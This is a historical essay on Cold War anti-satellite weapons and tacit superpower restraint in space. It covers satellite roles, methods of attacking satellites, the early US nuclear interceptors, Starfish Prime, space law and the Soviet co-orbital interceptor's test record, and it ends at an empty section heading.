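# Anti-satellite weapons and tacit restraint in space during the Cold War

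## What satellites did for each side and how they could be attacked

Anti-satellite weapons (ASATs) destroy, disable or blind satellites. The United States carried out the first test in 1959, two years after the first satellite went into orbit. Over the next three decades, it and the Soviet Union developed interceptors, tested them in space and kept some ready to launch. No public record shows either country destroying one of the other's satellites. This may be a case of tacit restraint, in which each of two rivals, without a formal agreement, holds back from something it could do because it expects the other to hold back too. Whether it is depends partly on how valuable the satellites were to their owners and how hard they were to hit.

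### Functions and orbits

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every ninety minutes while the ground turns beneath it, so it passes over any one place only briefly, and anyone with a good radar can predict when. Higher orbits take longer. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, takes a day to circle the Earth and so stays over one spot.

Reconnaissance satellites photograph the ground or collect radio and radar signals. The photographic ones fly in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km) because a camera captures finer detail at close range. In peacetime both governments used them to check compliance with arms treaties, which from 1972 prohibited interference with these satellites. Steve Fetter (1988), in *Protecting Our Military Space Systems*, pointed out that the same satellites could become threatening in a nuclear war, since their pictures might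 reveal surviving forces to target in a second round of strikes.

Early-warning satellites detect missile launches by the heat of the exhaust. The United States kept three in geostationary orbit. According to Fetter, they detected a launch about 15 minutes before ground radars could, which doubled the time for a decision, and they provided an independent check on whether an attack was real. The Soviet network had eight of its planned nine satellites in orbit in 1983. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1983), a secret estimate since declassified, the network gave about 30 minutes' notice of missiles from American silos but did not cover the waters where American submarines patrolled.

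Communications satellites relayed orders and reports. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985), a study for the US Congress, gives one estimate that about 70 percent of American military electronic communications passed through satellites, though much of that traffic was administrative. Navigation satellites sent radio signals that receivers used to calculate their position. The first American system, Transit, served submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Its successor NAVSTAR, now better known as GPS, also served aircraft and land vehicles.

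Ocean-surveillance satellites came closest to being part of a weapon. One Soviet type bounced radar signals off ships, another picked up the ships' own radio and radar emissions, and both could send positions directly to Soviet vessels armed with long-range anti-ship missiles. In *Final Report of the Ad Hoc NSC Space Panel*, Smith reported a White House technical panel's view in 1976 that this threat to the US fleet alone justified building an American ASAT. Without the satellites, the Soviet navy would have had to find distant ships with aircraft and submarines, which the US Navy already knew how to fight. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment was less alarmed. With only one or two of these satellites working at a time, as was usual in peacetime, a ship came into view intermittently and might slip away between passes. More satellites in wartime would have made it harder for ships to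 escape detection.

The table gives typical orbits in the 1980s, from figures in Fetter and the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Function | American satellites | Soviet satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic reconnaissance | Low, at times under 200 km | Low, about 170 to 415 km |
| Ocean surveillance | Low | About 250 km (radar) and 425 to 445 km (radio and radar signals) |
| Navigation | About 1,000 km (Transit), 20,000 km (NAVSTAR) | About 19,000 km (the newer system, GLONASS) |
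| Communications | Mostly geostationary | Geostationary, low, and long ellipses from 400 to 40,000 km |
| Early warning | Geostationary | Long ellipses from 760 to 40,000 km |

### Two unlike fleets

In 1983 each country had about 110 working satellites, by the CIA's count. To maintain that number, the Soviet Union launched about 100 times a year and the United States about 20. The first Soviet photographic satellites had lasted 13 days on average and a second generation lasted up to 49, so the Soviet military launched around 30 of them a year. Fetter, writing five years later, thought the Soviet fleet was nearly twice as large as the American one, but gave the same five-to-one ratio for launches. The Soviet Union launched 29 times during the Falklands war of 1982. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Strides in Space* explained that most of the satellites that were not for photography were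 scheduled replacements for older ones, not a response to the fighting.

The American fleet had fewer, more capable satellites that lasted for years. This was cheaper and, in peacetime, better, but it made each loss more damaging. In *Soviet Anti-Satellite Capability*, a 1976 memorandum, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft warned President Ford that the country depended heavily on a small number of low-altitude satellites and had done very little to protect them. Twelve years later, a commission concluded that American military satellites were still designed mainly for peacetime, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Cites U.S. ‘Weakness in Space’*.

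Geography widened the gap in how much the two sides depended on satellites. The United States had forces and allies across two oceans and needed satellites to talk to them, while Soviet commanders could often use landlines. The Soviet Union was also a closed country, so the United States used satellites to gather the kind of information that Soviet officials in the United States could often obtain legally on the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States was more dependent, but cautioned that nobody could meaningfully quantify the difference.

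Trading satellite losses therefore seemed, in theory, to favor Moscow. CIA analysts thought Soviet leaders might see an advantage in heavy losses on both sides because they could launch replacements quickly. A December 1985 estimate, now public at the National Archives, put one Soviet rocket type's surge capacity at ten launches a day. But the replacements needed launchpads, and no Soviet pad was hardened against nuclear attack. Ocean-surveillance satellites also went up from the same facilities as the Soviet interceptor, so the two would have competed for those facilities in a war. Fetter doubted that rapid replacement would matter much in a real conflict.

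### Ways to attack a satellite

An attacker first has to find the satellite and predict its path. Radar does this well for low orbits, but a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a satellite twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the signal. Reflected sunlight weakens only with the square of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the light. Both powers therefore used telescopes to search high orbits, although telescopes on the ground do not work by day or through cloud.

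**Nuclear burst.** This method needs the least accuracy. By Fetter's figures, a nuclear warhead exploding in space can damage satellites tens to thousands of kilometres away, depending on its yield and the target's shielding. However, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A History of Anti-Satellite Programs* (2012), the burst would destroy every nearby satellite in its line of sight, including friendly ones, and the added radiation in low orbit would damage many more in the following weeks. A burst would also break the 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in space, and no government could pass it off as a malfunction. The CIA thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to risk it while a war was still conventional.

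**Co-orbital approach.** A co-orbital interceptor enters orbit, approaches its target and attacks at close range. It must launch when the target's orbital plane passes over the launch site. For a low satellite this happens twice a day, so the average wait is six hours. The Soviet interceptor then needed one or two orbits, or an hour and a half to three hours, to catch up. Its radar guided it to within tens of metres, and an explosive charge threw shrapnel at the target. A slow approach makes guidance easier but gives the defender time to notice and perhaps move the satellite. American analysts also worried about a "space mine", an interceptor that would trail its target for months and explode on command. Fetter knew of none that existed.

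A direct-ascent interceptor climbs straight to its target without entering orbit. It reaches low satellites within minutes, and it needs less energy for a given payload than a co-orbital attack, so the weapon can be smaller. Early versions carried nuclear warheads to make up for poor guidance. Later "hit-to-kill" versions destroyed the target by colliding with it, without an explosive charge, which required a homing system that was much harder to build. The attack is easy to detect because the satellite breaks up into fragments that endanger other spacecraft, and the launch can be traced to the country responsible.

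A **laser** beam reaches its target almost instantly. At low power it can "dazzle" an optical sensor, overloading it temporarily. At higher power it can permanently ruin the sensor or damage the satellite's structure. A ground-based laser needs clear sky and a satellite overhead. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that suitable passes of a low-orbit satellite over a given site might come days or weeks apart. American estimates of Soviet laser capabilities were imprecise. The December 1985 document at the National Archives gave one laser at the Sary Shagan test range a possible reach of 100 to 400 km for structural damage and 500 to 3,000 km for damage to delicate components. A laser attack leaves much less debris than a collision, and the victim may not know for some time who was responsible, or even that an attack took place.

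**Jamming** drowns out a satellite's radio link with a stronger signal. Against a distant satellite, this takes powerful transmitters and large steerable antennas, typically 12 to 25 metres across, on land or on ships. Sending false signals, or "spoofing", takes less power but requires detailed knowledge of the satellite's frequencies and receivers. Because jamming destroys nothing and its effect ends when the transmitter is switched off, the CIA judged it the most likely first Soviet move against American satellites in a war. The CIA based this judgment on what Soviet equipment could do and had no evidence of any Soviet unit with that mission. The director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in signals, dissented on whether the Soviet Union intended to jam satellites at all.

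**Attack on ground stations.** A satellite is of little use without the stations that control it and receive its data, and an attacker can hit those with ordinary bombs, missiles or saboteurs. The CIA considered launch and control sites the most vulnerable links in the Soviet system. Owners can reduce the danger by having many stations and putting some on trucks or ships. The attacker's difficulty is mostly political, because striking a ground station means attacking some country's territory, probably with people inside the station.

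An attacker who uses one of the quieter methods, such as burning out a circuit or a sensor, cannot easily confirm that it worked, because the satellite looks the same from outside. Fetter expected most attackers to want damage they could see, but visible damage would also tell the victim that an attack had taken place. A government hoping to disable an important satellite without starting a larger fight therefore had no method that was both certain and deniable.

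### Restraint in building, testing and using

A country can hold back from building a weapon, from testing it, or from using it, and the superpowers' record differs sharply among these.

Both sides showed little restraint in building anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet interceptor remained in service until 1993. The United States kept nuclear-armed interceptors ready from 1963 until the mid-1970s and then had none for a decade. Neglect explains that gap better than policy does. Scowcroft (1976) told Ford in *U.S. Anti-Satellite Capability* that work on a non-nuclear replacement had received little emphasis, and the Defense Department was by then planning to spend more. Promises not to build them were also hard to trust. The White House panel of 1976 considered a ban on possession impossible to verify, and the small American missile of the 1980s would have been easy to hide.

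Testing is easier to monitor because it takes place in orbit, where the other side's radars can follow it. The Soviet Union tested its anti-satellite weapon between 1976 and 1982, when the United States had no comparable weapon to test. The Soviet Union announced a halt in 1983, and the United States first tested its missile over the next two years. At the end of 1985, Congress barred American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them.

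Neither side appears to have physically destroyed the other's satellites. The public record is weaker evidence that both also refrained from jamming and dazzling, because these leave no wreckage.

In April 1976, the Soviet Union had just tested its interceptor for the second time in two months. Scowcroft told the president that the Soviets could probably shut down American satellite photography for periods of up to years, if they were willing to risk "serious repercussions". The photography satellites were few, flew low, and followed predictable paths, and the United States had no interceptor of its own to respond with. Yet no such attack is known to have happened, then or later.

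The absence of war may partly explain the restraint. In 1983 the CIA judged that the Soviets were unlikely to try to destroy American satellites short of direct conflict between the two countries, but highly likely to try once NATO and the Warsaw Pact were fighting. Because the record covers only peacetime and crises, it is impossible to tell from it whether the two governments would have treated any satellite as off limits in the war for which they had built the weapons.

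## The first interceptors and the acceptance of reconnaissance satellites, 1959–1972

The United States first tested a weapon against a satellite on 13 October 1959, when a B-47 bomber in the Bold Orion program launched an experimental missile toward the American research satellite Explorer VI. Leitenberg's *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons*, a case study from the early 1980s, puts the closest approach at about four miles (6 km), while the Office of Technology Assessment's *ASAT Arms Control* puts it at 20 miles (32 km). A conventional explosive would have failed at either distance. The nuclear warhead that American interceptors carried five years later could destroy a satellite about five miles away, so a similar warhead would have worked at the shorter distance.

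President Eisenhower was wary of going further. The Air Force wanted to develop a satellite interceptor called SAINT, but Herbert York, then the Pentagon's research chief, recalled that Eisenhower restricted it to study and ordered that nobody publicize it because "we didn't want anybody else interfering with our satellites". George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, opposed anti-satellite missiles on similar grounds. He argued that satellites were far more important to the United States because the Soviet Union could get most of the same information from the open American press. Kistiakowsky wrote in the mid-1970s that this argument had succeeded.

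### SAINT and the nuclear-armed missiles

SAINT nevertheless became a development project at the end of 1960, weeks before Eisenhower left office. An unmanned spacecraft was to come within 50 feet (15 metres) of a Soviet satellite and examine it with radiation sensors and other instruments. Later versions were also meant to destroy the target. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would station nuclear bombs in orbit, and the Air Force argued that it had to inspect a satellite before attacking it. The Air Force also wanted to put its own crews in space and could use the inspection mission to justify asking for them.

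The project was too ambitious for its time. Four interceptors and four targets were projected to cost $56 million, but the Air Force had spent over $100 million by December 1962, when it canceled the test flights before any took place. According to studies, the planned flights had a very low chance of reaching their targets. NORAD, the air-defense command that would have operated the system, objected that an opponent could exhaust it with cheap decoys.

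Defense Secretary Robert McNamara chose a simpler approach, using nuclear-armed direct-ascent interceptors adapted from existing missile designs. The Army's version, Program 505, used the Nike-Zeus, which was designed to shoot down other missiles, and was based on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. According to Chun's *Shooting Down a "Star"* (2000), it carried a 400-kiloton warhead and could climb to about 280 km. In May 1963 one of these missiles passed close to a target in orbit. The next month McNamara ordered the Army to keep one ready, so that he could have a satellite destroyed "by a phone call". The system went on alert on 1 August 1963 and remained on alert for a year, as Grier notes in *Project Spike The Flying Tomato*. McNamara then gave the task to the Air Force, whose interceptor had a longer reach and cost less.

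That interceptor, Program 437, was a Thor, a missile the Air Force had originally built to carry nuclear warheads to targets on the ground. From June 1964 two of them stood on alert on Johnston Island, southwest of Hawaii. Trackers needed six to 12 hours to work out an interception, and the crew then had to launch within a window of five seconds. In a training launch in April 1965, a dummy warhead passed 0.89 nautical miles (1.6 km) from an old navigation satellite, easily close enough for a nuclear warhead but much too far for a conventional one. The island had only two launchpads, so a group of satellites or decoys would have overwhelmed the system.

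President Johnson revealed both systems in September 1964, while campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who had accused him of being soft on defense. Leitenberg considers them token deployments with a mainly political purpose. A Soviet bomb in orbit would have had little military value, but it would have frightened people, and American leaders wanted to be able to say they could destroy it. According to John McLucas, a later secretary of the Air Force, McNamara also wanted to be able to respond in kind if the Soviets interfered with American satellites.

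### The damage from Starfish Prime

Program 437 grew out of Starfish Prime, a nuclear test above the same island. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device at an altitude of 400 km.

Most of the known damage came slowly, after the initial burst of X-rays. The radioactive debris from such an explosion gives off high-energy electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field traps them. They spiral around the field lines, bounce between north and south, and drift around the planet until they form a belt. Each time a satellite in low orbit passes through this belt, its total radiation dose rises. Its solar cells produce less and less power, and its transistors may eventually stop working.

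The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had predicted that the magnetic field would trap the electrons, and three small American explosions in 1958 had confirmed it. The device in Starfish Prime was several hundred times as powerful as those. Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010), in *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, counted 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or went up in the following weeks. At least eight suffered damage that definitely came from the test. These are some of the best-documented cases:

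| Satellite | Damage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transit 4B (US Navy navigation) | Solar-cell current fell 22 percent in 20 days | Stopped transmitting 24 days after the test |
| TRAAC (American research) | Solar-cell current fell 22 percent in 28 days | Stopped transmitting 36 days after the test |
| Ariel 1 (British-American science) | Solar cells lost 25 percent of their efficiency | Ran short of power 104 hours after the test, then lost data intermittently |
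| Telstar (communications) | Radiation damaged transistors in the command system | First faults after about a month, complete failure in February 1963 |

Telstar was launched the day after the bomb exploded and flew into the radiation belt that the test had left behind. The belt also endangered people. President Kennedy's administration postponed further high-altitude tests until the astronaut Walter Schirra had made his flight that autumn. An Air Force spokesman later said that the remaining radiation would have killed Schirra if he had flown above 640 km.

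All the satellites in the table belonged to the United States or were joint projects with an ally. Leitenberg writes that the explosion destroyed Soviet satellites too, but Conrad and colleagues found no record of problems with them. Soviet secrecy may be the reason. Soviet satellites may also have been tougher, since much of their electronics sat inside thick pressurized containers that would have blocked some of the electrons. In that case, a nuclear explosion in orbit would have harmed the American fleet more than the Soviet one, no matter which country caused it.

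The Air Force at first welcomed the results of Starfish Prime because they showed that a nuclear explosion could disable satellites without a direct hit. Two months later, General Bernard Schriever cited them when he proposed arming Thors as interceptors. But using one in combat would have nearly repeated the test, since the same type of missile would have carried a warhead of roughly a megaton from the same island. The explosion could have disabled the satellites that the weapon was supposed to help protect. Chun adds that the Soviet Union might have mistaken it for the start of a nuclear war.

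The Space Review's *Dark territory* describes a March 1972 memorandum in which the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran American reconnaissance satellites, warned that using the interceptor would break the treaty against nuclear tests in space and "seriously damage or disable much of the U.S. space inventory". The United States had spent about $700 million since 1962 on inspecting, attacking and tracking satellites, and this was its only interceptor. The Air Force had already put the missiles on standby by 1970, and it removed them from the island by 1975. In 1979 the government told Congress that it had retired them because using them would probably have damaged American satellites and because the Soviet Union had never put nuclear weapons in orbit.

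### Was the small American program deliberate?

The United States could have built a larger force, or a non-nuclear one that was safer to use. Leitenberg asks whether it held back "on purpose, or coincidentally" because its more ambitious projects had failed. If the program stayed small for lack of money or technology, it is not an example of restraint.

Much of the evidence points to coincidence. SAINT failed because of its cost and engineering. Program 922, meant as a non-nuclear successor to the Thor, reportedly failed its tests. McNamara was trying to control the defense budget and thought the Air Force's plans for crews in space were extravagant. In Leitenberg's view, he approved the two nuclear missiles partly to compensate for the projects he was cancelling. They were cheap, and they reduced the pressure for something bigger. Krepon and Clary (2003), in *Space Assurance or Space Dominance?*,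 suggest that purpose-built weapons may also have seemed less necessary because both superpowers had weapons designed for other purposes that could damage satellites.

There is also evidence of deliberate restraint, most directly under Eisenhower. York and Kistiakowsky, who both took part in the decisions, said the reason was concern for American satellites. But restraint was easy then, because there was hardly any hardware to give up. McNamara and his senior officials later spoke of wanting to avoid an arms race in space. Leitenberg found no unclassified statement that this was why they kept the anti-satellite program small, although former officials warned him that the real reasons for such decisions were often never written down. He thought the years after 1968 were probably the best test, because the Soviet Union had begun testing its own interceptor and the United States made no large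 effort to match it until 1977. Even so, he could only speculate that American officials wanted to avoid a contest that would endanger their satellites.

Chun describes a clearer case from 1966. The Air Force had replaced the warhead on some Thors with a camera to photograph satellites in passing. After successful trials against old American rocket stages, it scheduled a flight for 6 April to photograph a Soviet satellite. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Intelligence Board, which coordinated the intelligence agencies, vetoed it as too provocative. The board worried that the Soviets knew Johnston Island as an anti-satellite base and might mistake any launch from there for a nuclear attack on their satellites. The Air Force considered building a separate launch site, found it too expensive and cancelled the camera program that November.

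In this case the United States could have approached a Soviet satellite but chose not to because of how Moscow might react. The veto is better evidence of deliberate restraint than the size of the missile force. American officials' immediate concern was a dangerous misunderstanding, and the veto does not show that they expected the Soviets to hold back in return.

### The Soviet objection to spying from space

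American reconnaissance satellites also faced a legal challenge. In 1956 the Soviet Union had protested against American balloons over its territory, claiming that a country's sovereignty extended upward without limit. The next year it launched Sputnik, which flew over much of the world without other countries' permission. According to a study the National Reconnaissance Office released in 2015, Soviet lawyers then looked for a new theory that would allow Sputnik but prohibit "space espionage".

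The American government saw nothing illegal in observation from orbit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*, officials compared it to watching a country from a ship on the high seas. They held that it was not an act of aggression, even if its purpose was military. Donald Quarles, a senior defense official, had said that the United States would not object if Soviet satellites did the same.

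The Soviet Union objected anyway, and National Reconnaissance Office documents record several private protests in 1961 and early 1962. In June 1962 it submitted a draft declaration on the use of space to the United Nations. As the Union of Concerned Scientists quotes it, the draft called gathering intelligence by satellite "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* says that when countries discussed a duty to return spacecraft that came down on foreign soil by accident, the Soviet bloc and some other countries raised the question of exempting reconnaissance satellites. In September a Reuter report, *Little Accord On Space Co-operation*, listed the proposed ban on "espionage" equipment among the main points of disagreement. The United States had rejected the whole Soviet plan.

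In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), Kennedy warned that negotiations on disarmament and the peaceful uses of space were raising the question of whether satellite reconnaissance was legitimate. The officials he asked to set a policy wanted to keep the United States free to operate its satellites without anyone's consent, prevent other countries from interfering with them politically or physically, and keep the details secret. The government therefore had to defend the legality of observing from space in general while saying very little about its own activities there.

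### The change of 1963

The Soviet position softened during 1963. That summer Cleveland and Meeker, two State Department officials, recommended a new approach to Moscow on space law in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Cleveland)*, addressed to the secretary of state. They saw encouraging signs in the nuclear test ban talks and in the Soviet Union's break with China. The United States had recently complained that the Soviet Union had failed to register six space launches, and Moscow's reply was hostile in tone but milder on some points than its earlier propaganda. The Soviet ambassador to the United Nations was reportedly "eager for consultations". Cleveland and Meeker admitted that these signs might not mean a change of policy, but thought it worth finding out.

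In October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously called on countries not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, after both superpowers had said they had no intention of doing so. In December it unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space, which included elements of the American proposals and did not ban reconnaissance.

The American memorandum shows a change in tone, but not why Soviet leaders dropped their demand. One likely reason is that the Soviet Union had begun flying its own photographic satellites in 1962, so a ban would have applied to those satellites too. Soviet leaders may also have wanted better relations after the test-ban talks.

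The timing matters for the question of restraint because the Soviet Union had largely given up its public case against American reconnaissance satellites before it gained a non-nuclear way to attack them. When its objections were strongest, it had not tested an interceptor against a target in orbit. It did have nuclear weapons that could explode at the right height, and according to Conrad and colleagues, it set off 300 kilotons at 290 km in October 1962. But a nuclear attack would have been an extreme response to reconnaissance. The non-nuclear interceptor began its tests against targets in 1968, about five years after the Soviet Union had stopped pressing for a ban on reconnaissance satellites.

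### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the promise not to orbit nuclear weapons legally binding. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that the United States wanted its reconnaissance to be seen as legitimate and wanted protection from Soviet space weapons. The Soviet Union had concluded that arms control in space worked to its advantage.

Inspection had been an obstacle to an earlier agreement. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a separate ban on weapons in space because the United States could not accept inspections itself and, in their view, should not sign a ban without them. The 1963 resolution avoided the problem because it was not a treaty. Kennedy said it was "not an agreement" and that the United States would take its own precautions, by which he meant in part the interceptors it was building. By 1967 the secretaries of state and defense were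 willing to tell the Senate that the United States could recognize a hostile satellite without inspecting it.

The Outer Space Treaty gave satellites only limited protection, as the Office of Technology Assessment explained in its review of the law. It required countries to follow international law in space and to consult each other before doing anything that might cause "potentially harmful interference" with peaceful activities. But it did not forbid a country to build or test weapons against satellites, as long as it did not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Even the nuclear-armed Thors on Johnston Island were allowed, because direct-ascent interceptors do not enter orbit. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited exploding their warheads in space, but not keeping them on the launchpad. A country could also argue that an attack on a satellite was lawful self-defense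 under the UN Charter.

### The non-interference clauses of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) gave reconnaissance satellites more specific protection through two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against missiles, and an interim agreement limited the missiles themselves. Neither side would let foreign inspectors travel freely around its missile bases, so the agreements relied on "national technical means", the treaty term for a country's own monitoring systems, to verify compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's systems.

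Neither agreement mentioned satellites, but both governments understood that the term included them. The Soviet Union had tried to outlaw spying from space ten years earlier, and now it had promised not to interfere with the American satellites that checked its missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that observers took this as tacit acceptance that the satellites were legitimate. The United States gained a promise of protection without having to describe its satellites publicly. Secrecy was still a concern, and the committee that grew out of Kennedy's 1962 memorandum studied how ratifying SALT would affect what the government could disclose, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *NSAM 156 Committee*.

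The promise covered only monitoring "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". In theory, a government could have used these words to revive the argument that spying from space was illegal. But that would have been hard to reconcile with a treaty that depended on such monitoring, and it would have put the government's own satellites at risk.

The larger gaps were that the clauses protected only satellites that checked compliance with these agreements, and only in peacetime. Satellites that guided ships or helped forces in battle had no such protection. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents safeguarded early-warning satellites differently, by requiring each side to notify the other of signs of interference with its warning systems. Later arms treaties repeated the non-interference promise, up to New START, which ended in 2026.

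The clauses also did not stop either country from developing, testing or deploying anti-satellite weapons. The ABM Treaty restricted these weapons only if they could also intercept long-range missiles. Krepon and Clary write that both superpowers clearly understood that a major war between them would extend into space. Each had promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites while the treaties were in effect, but both remained free to prepare for a time when the treaties no longer were.

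The Soviet Union went on testing its interceptor after its promise of 1972. The tests alarmed the United States, but the Soviets attacked their own target satellites, which the promise did not cover. The Space Review's *To attack or deter?* seems to overlook this when it remarks that the testing continued "despite" the promise.

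## The Soviet co-orbital interceptor, 1963–1982

The Soviet interceptor was called Istrebitel Sputnikov ("satellite destroyer"), or IS. It was the only kind of co-orbital interceptor that either side put into service during the Cold War.

Vladimir Chelomei, who ran a leading Soviet missile and spacecraft design bureau, conceived the interceptor in 1959, according to memoirs by Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei, cited in RussianSpaceWeb's *IS anti-satellite system*. Chelomei presented his plans to the Soviet leader in April 1960, and the decision to develop the weapon followed in March 1961. RussianSpaceWeb concludes that the aim was to stop American spy satellites, not to match American anti-satellite projects. This fits Soviet diplomacy at the time, which sought a ban on those satellites. By 1965 the aim was broader, and a Soviet military dictionary described the mission as destroying any space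 systems that an enemy used for military purposes.

The engineers also considered more elaborate weapons. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) lists an interceptor that would inspect its target before attacking, one that would capture a satellite and return it to Earth, and spacecraft armed with lasers or particle beams. According to *ASAT*, a page on the space-history site Astronautix, a satellite that destroyed itself along with its target was the cheapest option and the quickest to develop.

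### From Polyot to the finished weapon

Chelomei meant to launch the interceptor on his own UR-200 missile, but the missile was late, so the first two prototypes flew on rockets from his rival, Sergei Korolev. The Soviet Union launched the prototypes on 1 November 1963 and 12 April 1964 and announced them as Polyot ("flight") 1 and 2. Both flights tested whether the spacecraft could change its orbit repeatedly, and neither had a target. Polyot 1 fired its engines hundreds of times and tilted its orbital plane, which takes a great deal of fuel.

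Khrushchev cancelled the UR-200 in 1964, leaving the interceptor without a rocket. Another design bureau adapted the R-36, a large intercontinental missile known in the West as the SS-9, to carry it, and the two first flew together in October 1967. The finished interceptor was 4.2 metres long and weighed about 1,400 kg, including 300 kg of explosive. When the charge went off, the body broke into 12 groups of fragments.

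### An interception step by step

Ground radars measured the target's orbit, and a control centre near Moscow calculated where the interceptor should meet it. The crew launched when the target's orbital plane passed over the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan, so the interceptor started in nearly the same plane and did not have to use fuel to turn. The interceptor then followed a programmed series of engine burns until its own radar could find the target and guide it the rest of the way.

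The first interception attempt began on 19 October 1968, when the Soviet Union launched a target, Kosmos 248, into an orbit between 490 and 551 km high. (Kosmos was a cover name for satellites of many kinds.) The interceptor, Kosmos 249, followed the next day, entering an orbit between 136 and 254 km before climbing to an elliptical one between 514 and 2,177 km. The lowest point of this second orbit was at the target's height, so the interceptor could dive on the target from above.

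One circuit of the first orbit takes about 88 minutes and one of the second about 113, or 3 hours 20 minutes in all. This is close to RussianSpaceWeb's figure of three and a half hours from launch to interception. A satellite in an elliptical orbit moves fastest at its lowest point, where Kosmos 249 would have been travelling at about 8.0 km a second and its target at 7.6. At a closing speed of 0.4 km a second, it would have covered the last kilometre in two and a half seconds, so the fuse had very little time to fire.

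Kosmos 249 flew past its target and exploded. Western analysts judged that it had been more than a kilometre away, too far to destroy the target, and recorded the test as a failure. According to later accounts based on Russian information, the flight was meant only to test the homing and self-destruct systems. On 1 November another interceptor, Kosmos 252, followed almost the same path and exploded within a kilometre of the same target, leaving up to 139 pieces of debris large enough to track.

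Sources disagree widely on how close the interceptor had to come to its target. *ASAT* gives a specified lethal radius of 1 km, falling to 400 metres in a head-on approach and rising to 2 km in a chase. Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) gives the fragments an effective range of 50 metres. *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs*, a book chapter written after the Cold War, mentions 8 km. The 8 km figure is hard to believe. If fragments spread evenly in all directions, their density falls with the square of the distance, so a satellite 1 km away would receive 1/400 as many hits as one at 50 metres, and a satellite 8 km away would receive 1/25,600 as many. Concentrating the fragments in one direction would have increased the hits, but probably not enough to make 8 km plausible.

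From 1971 the targets were armoured satellites that counted fragment hits and radioed the results to the ground. The designers expected each target to survive as many as three attacks, so a test could succeed without breaking up its target.

### Twenty tests and two sets of results

The table lists all 20 interception attempts. The target heights come from RussianSpaceWeb. *ASAT* supplies the guidance, what Western observers concluded about the results, and what it presents as the actual results.

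| Date | Interceptor and target (Kosmos numbers) | Target height (km) | Guidance | Western result | Later account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1968 | 249 against 248 | 490–551 | Radar | Failure | Success |
| Nov 1968 | 252 against 248 | 490–551 | Radar | Success | Success |
| Oct 1970 | 374 against 373 | 490–553 | Radar | Failure | Success |
| Oct 1970 | 375 against 373 | 490–553 | Radar | Success | Success |
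| Feb 1971 | 397 against 394 | 574–619 | Radar | Success | Success |
| Apr 1971 | 404 against 400 | 995–1,016 | Radar | Success | Success |
| Dec 1971 | 462 against 459 | 226–277 | Radar | Success | Success |
| Feb 1976 | 804 against 803 | 554–624 | Radar | Failure | Success |
| Apr 1976 | 814 against 803 | 554–624 | Radar | Success | Success |
| Jul 1976 | 843 against 839 | 984–2,102 | Radar | Failure | Success |
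| Dec 1976 | 886 against 880 | 562–624 | Optical | Failure | Success |
| May 1977 | 910 against 909 | 991–2,112 | Radar | Failure | Failure |
| Jun 1977 | 918 against 909 | 991–2,112 | Radar | Success | Failure |
| Oct 1977 | 961 against 959 | 153–891 | Radar | Success | Success |
| Dec 1977 | 970 against 967 | 973–1,013 | Optical | Failure | Success |
| May 1978 | 1009 against 967 | 973–1,013 | Optical | Failure | Success |
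| Apr 1980 | 1174 against 1171 | 976–1,117 | Optical | Failure | Failure |
| Feb 1981 | 1243 against 1241 | 973–1,009 | Optical | Failure | Failure |
| Mar 1981 | 1258 against 1241 | 973–1,009 | Radar | Success | Failure |
| Jun 1982 | 1379 against 1375 | 990–1,021 | Disputed | Failure | Success |

Western observers counted nine successes and the later account lists 15. The two disagree on the results of half the tests. In its December 1985 estimate, the CIA also counted nine successes, all in 15 tests of the radar-guided interceptor, and none in five tests of a version with an optical sensor. It evidently placed the 1982 flight in the radar-guided group, while *ASAT* lists it as optical. *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs* gives a total of 16 successes, but its descriptions of the flights include more than four failures.

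The disagreement comes partly from the limits of what observers could see. Western radars could not follow a spacecraft deep over Soviet territory, and some analysts suspected that Kosmos 843 had manoeuvred there unseen in July 1976. Observers also could not reliably judge a test's success by whether the interceptor exploded. *ASAT* suggests that the Soviet Union may have deceived them deliberately, because it sometimes destroyed interceptors or brought them down after they had done their job. But the same page explains that later tests left the charge unexploded to avoid creating debris, which could have misled Western observers unintentionally.

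The later account is not always more convincing. It counts Kosmos 804 as a success, but *The United States and Soviet ASAT Programs* reports that it missed by about 80 nautical miles (150 km). The later account also rates two flights less favorably than the Western one does, including the March 1981 flight, which the CIA considered the interceptor's last success.

The optical sensor, which detected a satellite's reflected sunlight or heat, was lighter than radar, needed less power and was harder to jam. It would have made the interceptor more dangerous, but the engineers had trouble getting the sensor to work. In April 1980 Kosmos 1174 made three passes at its target over two days and missed by about 60, 43 and 20 km. The next interceptor came within 50 metres, according to *ASAT*, but its charge failed to explode. *ASAT* adds that these flights were partly meant to test whether interceptors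 still worked after long storage, which a country would need to know before relying on a stockpile in a war.

### Why testing stopped after 1971 and resumed in 1976

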